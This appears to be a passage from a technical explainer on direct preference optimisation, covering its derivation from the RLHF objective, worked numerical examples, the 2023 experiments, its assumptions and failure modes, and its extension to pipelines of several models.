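# Direct Preference Optimisation, for One Model and for Pipelines of Several Models

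## Preference training and pipelines of models: the background

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind the first version of ChatGPT. Both methods were designed for a single model answering a single person. Many AI products now chain several models together, and the person judging the result sees only the final output. Understanding DPO in such a chain requires a little probability, the basic steps of RLHF and an idea of how the chains go wrong.

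### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a text it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The model therefore fixes a probability for every complete text it could produce. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, derive it from the chain rule: the probability of an output $y$ given an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

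$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi$ is the model. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41. For a text of several hundred tokens, the product is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic may round it to zero, while the sum of the log-probabilities is a negative number of moderate size. Each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long texts tend to have low log-probabilities whatever their quality.

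This quantity is useful because one pass of the model over a text computes it exactly, no matter who or what wrote the text. It also varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can compute its gradient, the set of slopes that shows how to adjust each parameter to make that text more or less likely. In reinforcement learning, a model seen this way, as a distribution over outputs given an input, is called a policy.

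### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred. Raters could instead score each output on its own, say from 1 to 5. People find it hard to give such scores consistently, although scores appear to carry more information than preferences. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of dialogue systems, notes that raters giving absolute scores must apply the same standard from the first dialogue to the last, whereas raters picking the better of two dialogues only need to consider that pair. Different raters, or the same raters on different days, also have to share a scale. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes researchers who had collected image scores in seven sessions and then had to run eight more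 experiments, re-rating some of the images, to put the scores on a common scale.

In the aesthetic judgements that *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) analyses, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A 4 from one of these annotators therefore does not mean the same as a 4 from another. When annotators compared pairs instead, their individual rankings matched the group's modestly better, with correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for scores. Personal habits still affected the comparisons. Some annotators never declared a tie, while others did so in up to a quarter of cases. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converted each rater's scores into the comparisons they implied, and found that direct comparisons still produced more agreement and were faster to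 make.

People and models can also tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can produce a good one, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts among the main reasons why preference data works. However, a preference pair shows only which answer is better, not how good either one is, so the preferred answer may still be wrong.

To train on choices, one needs a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It starts from the assumption that every output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

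$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so people should choose the better output about 73% of the time. This rises from 50% with no gap to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Under this model, people agree more often as the gap grows, which seems reasonable.

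The formula depends only on the difference in reward. Rewards of 0 and 1 lead to the same choices as rewards of 100 and 101, so we cannot tell from comparisons which pair is right, however many we collect. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

### RLHF and its objective

RLHF in its classic form has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, which teaches it to respond to requests at all. They then sample pairs of answers from this model, have people choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and dispreferred answer $y_l$, its loss is

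$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Minimising the average loss over all pairs makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Early recipes followed OpenAI's InstructGPT, which by Lambert's account used about 10,000 example answers, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

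What the third stage maximises is expected reward minus beta times a KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number beta sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

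A simple example shows the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and answer A has a reward one point higher than answer B. Moving to 90% A and 10% B raises the expected reward by 0.4 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.37. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, well below the gain in reward. With beta at 2, the penalty is about 0.74, so making this move is worse than staying at the reference model.

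The KL term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, which is useful because the reward model only approximates what people like. The reward model has learned from comparisons between answers that the starting model produced, and Rafailov and colleagues give the first purpose of the KL term as keeping the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. Far from that region the scores are extrapolations, and optimising for high scores tends to favour answers whose scores are overestimates. The term also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy in theory puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

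The third stage needs reinforcement learning because sampling a token is a discrete draw, so the gradient of the score cannot pass back through it to the model's parameters. The score also normally arrives only once, for the complete answer, as Xiao and Zhu point out. Reinforcement learning handles both problems by sampling many answers and raising the log-probability of those that scored well, but it requires keeping several large models running and generating fresh text throughout training. DPO trains the policy on stored pairs with one classification-style loss, without a separate reward model or sampling.

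Lambert describes preference training as one of several stages developers now use to finish training a model, alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference training remains the natural tool when no program can check the result but a person can say which of two results is better.

### Pipelines

A pipeline is a system in which some models' outputs become other models' inputs before the final output. Each model or tool is a component. An intermediate output is anything one component passes to another, and the user normally does not see it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, call these systems "compound AI systems" and cite ChatGPT as an example, since it combines a language model with the image generator DALL-E and a web browser.

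A travel assistant can be built from two models. The planner breaks a request into steps, and the tool user turns each step into a call to a timetable or booking service. If the itinerary shown to the traveller misses a connection, the planner may have left out a step, or the tool user may have queried the wrong date.

Another common arrangement pairs a retriever, which selects passages from a collection of documents, with a writer, which composes an answer from them. It suits questions whose answers change over time, because the operator can update the documents without retraining the writer. But if the retriever returns last year's price list, even an excellent writer will quote outdated prices.

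In a third kind of pipeline, a language model writes captions and an image generator generates an image from each. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4, connected to DALL-E, the request "Generate three separate images of a cat being progressively angrier". In one run, GPT-4 wrote captions for a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat. In another, the captions were for a slightly annoyed cat, an angry cat and a furious cat. Both sets of captions escalate, and DALL-E drew each image as its caption described, but only the second set of images shows a clear progression.

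Wang and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4 cooperating inconsistently with DALL-E, but the full captions make that less certain. In the failed run, the cat changes from fluffy grey and white to short-haired black and white, and then to long-haired black with orange stripes. The setting also changes each time, and these changes would make any sequence harder to follow. But the cat also changes colour in the successful run, from white to grey to black. That run was for cartoons, in which an angry face is perhaps easier to exaggerate. An image generator that drew "a slight frown" more strongly might have fixed the failed run without any change to the captions.

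The same paper also includes a broader test than those two runs of one prompt. The researchers paired Llama-3-8B, a language model already tuned to follow instructions, with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. They requested sequences of three images in which some attribute, such as brightness or coldness, increases from each image to the next. A separate network scored the attribute in each image, and the scores rose in the right order in only 32% of the sequences. Chance would put three distinct scores in the right order about 17% of the time, so the pair did better than chance, but still poorly.

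The natural remedy is to train both models on people's judgements of the finished sequences, but this is difficult because the models are connected by text. Training normally follows gradients from a loss at the end back through every computation that contributed to it, and text breaks that path between the language model and the image generator because it is discrete. A small change to the language model's parameters might move the probability of a caption from 0.30 to 0.31, but the image generator still receives either the same caption or a different one, with no intermediate caption that would let the image improve gradually. In RLHF for a single model, the path breaks once, between the sampled answer and its score. A pipeline has a further break wherever one component passes text to another, and some components, such as a web search service, may offer no gradients at all. However, each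 language model's log-probability of the text it passed on can still be computed and is smooth in that model's own parameters. System-level DPO, which Wang and colleagues propose, builds on these log-probabilities.

The other difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which part of the pipeline made the result better or worse. Someone who prefers the second set of cats has expressed a system-level preference, a choice between two final outputs of the whole pipeline. Nobody can tell from that choice alone whether the captions or the drawing made the first set worse. Separate preferences on the captions would not settle this, because a caption's worth depends on the generator that will draw it, and a judge who read only the captions could well have approved both sets. It is also unsafe to treat everything in the losing run as bad. The caption for the very angry cat, with its flattened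 ears and bristling fur, may have been good, in which case training the language model to avoid it would make the pipeline worse.

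## How the loss is derived and what it does to a model

System-level DPO takes a loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived for a single model and applies it to a whole pipeline. They started from the RLHF objective and found a formula for the policy that maximises it. They then rearranged that formula to give the reward in terms of the policy, and substituted this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting loss contains no reward model, only probabilities that a language model can compute.

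### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single input $x$ and suppose for the moment that we know the reward of every possible answer. The KL divergence is an average over answers sampled from the policy, and so is the expected reward, so both fit inside one expectation:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

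Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ is the log of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms then merge into a single log-ratio:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{g(y)}\right], \qquad g(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This would be a KL divergence between the policy and $g$ if $g$ were a probability distribution. It is not, because its values over all possible answers need not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, repairs this:

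$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, so we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. The best policy's probability for each answer is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, with the results rescaled to sum to 1.

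Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and beta is 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Best policy | Log-ratio of best policy to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The weights in the fourth column add up to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing each weight by $Z$ gives the best policy. This policy scores 1.03 on the objective, compared with 0.70 for the reference model and 0.39 for always giving answer C.

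The higher beta is, the less the rewards move the probabilities. At a beta of 0.5, the same rewards give the three answers probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. At a beta of 5, the probabilities are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, so A is still the most likely answer although it has the lowest reward. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the log-odds between two answers under the best policy as their log-odds under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by beta. The objective therefore rewards improvement on the reference model, but that improvement may not be enough to make the better answer the most likely.

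Rafailov and colleagues took this closed-form solution from earlier work. It has little practical use on its own because $Z$ is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token texts.

### From the best policy to the loss

The new idea in DPO was to read the formula in the other direction. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

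$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.03. Adding it to the log-ratios in the last column of the table gives the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Someone who saw only the two sets of probabilities could not recover the rewards this way, since $Z$ depends on them. But they could subtract A's log-ratio from C's to get the correct reward gap, $0.97 - (-1.03) = 2$.

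The gap is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Both answers in a pair respond to the same input, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho^*(x,y_1) - \rho^*(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad \rho^*(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In reality nobody knows people's rewards, and so nobody knows $\pi^*$ either. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and adjusts those parameters until the formula makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Let $\rho_\theta$ be the log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, the loss is

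$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

This is the loss for training a reward model in RLHF, with beta times a log-ratio where the reward model's score used to be.

The three-answer example shows why minimising the loss should lead to the right policy. With reward gaps of 1 and 2, the Bradley-Terry model implies that people choose C over A 88% of the time, and choose B over A and C over B 73% of the time. Given a very large number of such choices, the average loss is lowest when the logistic function of each difference matches the observed share, which requires differences of 2, 1 and 1. The only distribution over A, B and C that produces these differences is 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. DPO therefore reaches the policy that RLHF aims for without estimating the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

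Each pair requires only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and under the reference model. In *Lecture 6*, a 2026 lecture on DPO, Lambert writes the whole loss in four lines of code. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its two numbers for every pair in advance and then remove the model from memory. Lambert estimates that this roughly halves peak memory use.

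The reference model also gives the two answers the same starting score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods of the same period that trained on preferences without reinforcement learning. One of them, SLiC-HF, pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer above that of the other by a fixed margin. Long texts tend to have low log-probabilities, so a long preferred answer starts at a disadvantage in SLiC-HF. DPO instead compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model. When training starts from a copy of that model, as it usually does, every pair begins with a difference of zero.

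Beta limits drift from the reference model indirectly, since the DPO loss contains no KL divergence term. Suppose fitting the data requires a difference of 1 inside the logistic function. The two log-ratios must then differ by 10 if beta is 0.1, but only by 2 if beta is 0.5. A larger beta thus lets the policy fit the same choices with a smaller change to its probabilities. Lambert points out that the dataset and beta determine the final distance from the reference model before training starts, whereas some reinforcement learning runs adjust the KL penalty during training.

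### What each training step does

Rafailov and colleagues call beta times the log-ratio the implicit reward of an answer, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y)$. The margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one. If $m$ is the margin, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient:

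$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the dispreferred answer down, but both depend on the same parameters, so a step can lower both. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that people would have made the opposite choice. Pairs that the policy already orders confidently and correctly therefore influence the step much less than pairs it orders wrongly.

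If a pair's log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the dispreferred one, the policy gives them about 7.4 and 0.37 times their reference probabilities. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the margin is 0.3, the loss is 0.55 and the weight is 0.43. Before training, all four log-probabilities cancel, so the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.85 and the weight 0.57.

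The weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43, even though the ratio between the two probabilities has grown by a factor of 20. At this beta, the margin has to reach about 2.9 before the weight drops to 0.05, which requires the log-ratios to differ by 29. This difference is easy to reach with long answers. If both have 200 tokens, it is enough for each token of the preferred answer to become 8% more probable and each token of the other 7% less probable.

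Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight and trained a model to raise the log-probability of preferred answers and lower that of dispreferred ones. When asked to summarise forum posts, the model produced long strings of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so a push of constant strength can lower it indefinitely and damage the model's general ability to write. In DPO, the weight reduces the push as the margin grows.

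### What rewards a log-ratio can express

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not exclude any preferences. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the input. Equivalent rewards imply the same choices, as with the earlier rewards of 0 and 1 against 100 and 101. They also have the same best policy, because adding a constant $c$ to all rewards for an input multiplies both $Z$ and every weight in the formula for $\pi^*$ by $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels.

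Rewards therefore fall into classes whose members all predict the same choices by people and lead to the same best policy. By the theorem, every class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any member of the class gives this reward. In the example, this changes the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the log-ratios from the table.

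Each class contains exactly one such reward. If two policies gave equivalent log-ratios, one policy's probabilities would be a constant multiple of the other's, and the constant would have to be 1 because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The proof requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero. Language models normally do, although the probability may be tiny.

The same algebra helps explain why the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is often unstable. Most recipes used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage. The constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not affect the best policy, but leaving it in the scores can make the gradient estimates vary widely from sample to sample. PPO therefore usually trains another network to estimate a baseline and subtracts that from the scores. DPO needs no baseline because its log-ratio already excludes the constant.

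### The trained policy as a reward model

After training, anyone with both models can compute the implicit reward of a new answer and use it to rank answers or label further pairs. It is also possible to break this reward down. Log-probabilities add up token by token, so the implicit reward does too, as *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

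$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

People judged only whole answers, so the individual terms may not mean anything. *From r to Q* (2024) examined them in a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers changed an answer to falsely mention a more senior job and a higher salary. The token-level rewards identified the false statements, while the rest of the answer scored about the same as before. This example illustrates that the method can work but does not measure how often it does.

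The theorem about reward classes does not establish how well an implicit reward judges answers outside the training data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the implicit reward with an ordinary reward model, using the same language models, data and loss for both. The only difference was that the ordinary reward model computed its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, through a small extra layer. The implicit reward was less accurate than the ordinary reward model when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers, but at least as accurate when they switched to mathematics or programming questions.

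They attribute this to implicit rewards depending heavily on the exact tokens. Training that raises the probability of "the train leaves at noon" does not necessarily raise the probability of "departure is at 12:00", and may even lower it.

Another possible explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must be able to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which the model has to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but it did not generate a single correct route. DPO can therefore teach a model to rank answers correctly without teaching it to produce correct ones.

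### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of at most six billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. The researchers used an existing sentiment classifier in place of human judgements, so they knew the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs, and marked the continuation with the more positive classifier score in each pair as preferred. Across 22 training runs with different settings, they compared the reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence.

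DPO even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. That version had the exact reward and the same objective as DPO, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. The result therefore depends partly on how well the researchers ran PPO. The choices in this test were also less noisy than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because the classifier always picked the continuation it scored higher, however small the gap.

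The second task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The model was GPT-J, with six billion parameters, and the preference pairs came from human judgements of another model's summaries. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summary above a human-written one about 61% of the time, and the PPO model's about 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of zero, which was PPO's best setting. PPO's results deteriorated much more than DPO's at higher temperatures, which make sampling more random. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

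Because the results depended heavily on GPT-4's judgement, the researchers also had 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, judge some of the summaries. In 272 judgements of DPO against PPO, the volunteers chose the DPO summary 58% of the time. The sampling error on that figure is at least six percentage points, since two people judged most of the comparisons.

How often GPT-4 chose DPO in the same comparison depended on the wording of its instructions. It chose DPO 47% of the time when told to consider only the important points, and 54% when also told to consider conciseness. The researchers used the second version for their main results because it was closer to the human judgements. With it, GPT-4 agreed with individual people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

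The third task used Anthropic's set of 170,000 dialogues between people and an AI assistant, each ending in a pair of answers. No suitable reference model existed, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the preferred answers. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 rated above the dataset's preferred answers. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for everyday use.

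GPT-4 also made mistakes as the judge here. When it compared answers to "what is 7 plus 2", it called the dataset's answer of 11 accurate and marked down the DPO model, which correctly said nine but then invented an "arithmetic-prefix method".

The dialogue test did not compare DPO with a working PPO model, because Rafailov and colleagues could not get one that others had published to outperform the untrained Pythia model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two methods on the same dialogues, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a more carefully tuned PPO with much larger batches. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that DPO works and is easy to run, but weak evidence that it beats well-tuned reinforcement learning.

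DPO probably succeeded mainly because it was easy to use. According to Lambert, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and it took until the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well. The method then spread through open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, and several 2025 models, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were still trained with it as one stage. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one.

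### The premises

The first four conditions below must hold for the policy that minimises the DPO loss to be the one that RLHF is meant to find. The fifth must hold for the loss to be computable at all.

1. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, this rules out ties and circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It does not limit DPO to pairs, since Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss for rankings of several answers, and $Z$ cancels there as well.

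2. Both outputs in a pair respond to the same input. With two different inputs, the formula would contain two different partition functions, and they would not cancel. In a pipeline, two final outputs may share the user's request while the image generator received a different caption for each, so a valid pair for the whole system is not automatically a valid pair for every component.

3. The policy can represent the optimum. The derivation treats the policy as a table in which training can set the probability of every answer separately, whereas a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO otherwise settles on the closest reward that the network can express, and that the number of comparisons for each pair affects which one is closest. Shi, Song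 and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO and RLHF reach equally good policies if the network can represent the best policy, the reward model can represent the true reward, and data are unlimited.

4. The data cover the answers that matter. If nobody had compared B with anything in the three-answer example, a policy of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 would have nearly the same loss as the correct one, because it has almost the same ratio of A to C. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs coverage of every answer that any policy might give, while for reinforcement learning with fresh samples it is enough to cover policies close to the reference model.

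5. The likelihoods are computable. The loss requires the log-probability of each complete output under both the policy and the reference model. A language model provides this in one pass over the text. Many image generators provide no exact value, and a pipeline may not either, because many different intermediate outputs could have led to the same final one.

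## Where the derivation's assumptions fail for a single model

Real training runs seldom satisfy all of DPO's assumptions. Preference datasets, for example, often contain only one judgement per pair and cover a tiny share of the possible answers. Researchers have proposed fixes for most of the resulting failures, usually small changes to the loss.

### Near-certain preferences

Under the Bradley-Terry model, any finite reward gap leaves some chance of choosing the worse answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if everyone prefers A to B, DPO needs an infinite reward gap to fit the data, and the best policy gives B a probability of zero. Changing beta doesn't prevent this, because an infinite gap divided by beta is still infinite.

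The unanimity may also be an accident of a small sample. If 80% of people prefer A, three people asked at random will all choose A about half the time, and a single judgement is always unanimous. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, even though people disagree about the pair.

RLHF fits its reward model to the same choices, so in theory it has the same problem. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, and beta can then restrain the policy during reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Stopping training early helps, but then the stopping point, rather than beta, limits how far the policy drifts.

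Their repair, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. They show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of an answer beating one from a fixed comparison policy $\mu$. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO uses the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1:

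$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The closed-form solution has the same shape as before, with the win rate in place of the reward. The log-ratios of two answers under the best policy therefore differ by the difference in their win rates, divided by beta. Nobody knows the win rates, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that training on individual choices leads to the same policy. Each pair enters once in each order, with a target of $1/\beta$ when the preferred answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. Combining the two gives

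$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, as before. The error is squared, so pushing the difference beyond $1/(2\beta)$ increases the loss. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 50% each and everyone prefers A. IPO then gives A a probability of 0.62 if beta is 1 and 0.993 if beta is 0.1, while DPO heads for 1 in both cases.

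A simulation with three answers and one recorded choice per pair (A over B, B over C, A over C) confirmed the difference. DPO ended with all its probability on A at every value of beta, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large. The policies in this simulation were lists of three numbers, so it shows that the argument is right but not how much the problem matters for a language model.

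### Choices that no reward can reproduce

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 73% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but no rewards produce these figures. A choice share of 73% corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C would be 2, and people would choose A over C 88% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting rewards give 66%, 66% and 80%, which preserves the order but understates the first two preferences and overstates the third.

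Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of misfit in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They add up the log-odds around a triangle of answers, A against B, B against C and C against A. Rewards can reproduce the choices only if the sum is zero for every triangle, and in the example it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Their measure, the triangle-curl, is the average of the squared sums. They prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the sum of two terms, one for the network's limits and one for the triangle-curl. A bigger network can remove only the first. Under some extra conditions on the size of the log-odds, the excess is also at least a positive constant times the triangle-curl.

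Circular preferences are a more serious case, and they can arise even if every person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting rewards are equal, so DPO leaves the policy at the reference model. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it hides three strong and different opinions. Liu and colleagues describe variants of DPO that keep such groups apart, for example by minimising the loss for the group the policy serves worst.

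None of this gives RLHF an advantage in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that a best-fitting finite reward exists. In that case, both methods optimise the policy for the wrong reward.

### A falling loss and a less likely answer

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios and puts no limit on either. Suppose beta is 0.1, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of −8 and the dispreferred answer has one of −26. The margin is 1.8 and the loss is 0.15, well below the 0.69 at the start of training, but the preferred answer is now about 3,000 times less likely than it was. Log-ratios of +9 and −9 would give the same loss. For an answer of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −8 only requires each token to become 4% less probable, so this can happen without any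 dramatic change in the model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO also controls only the ratio between the two answers, so IPO does not prevent this either.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers during DPO training. Whether it does harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. They tested this in the simplest setting they could find, where a model uses one token to say whether it agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. Each figure below is the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

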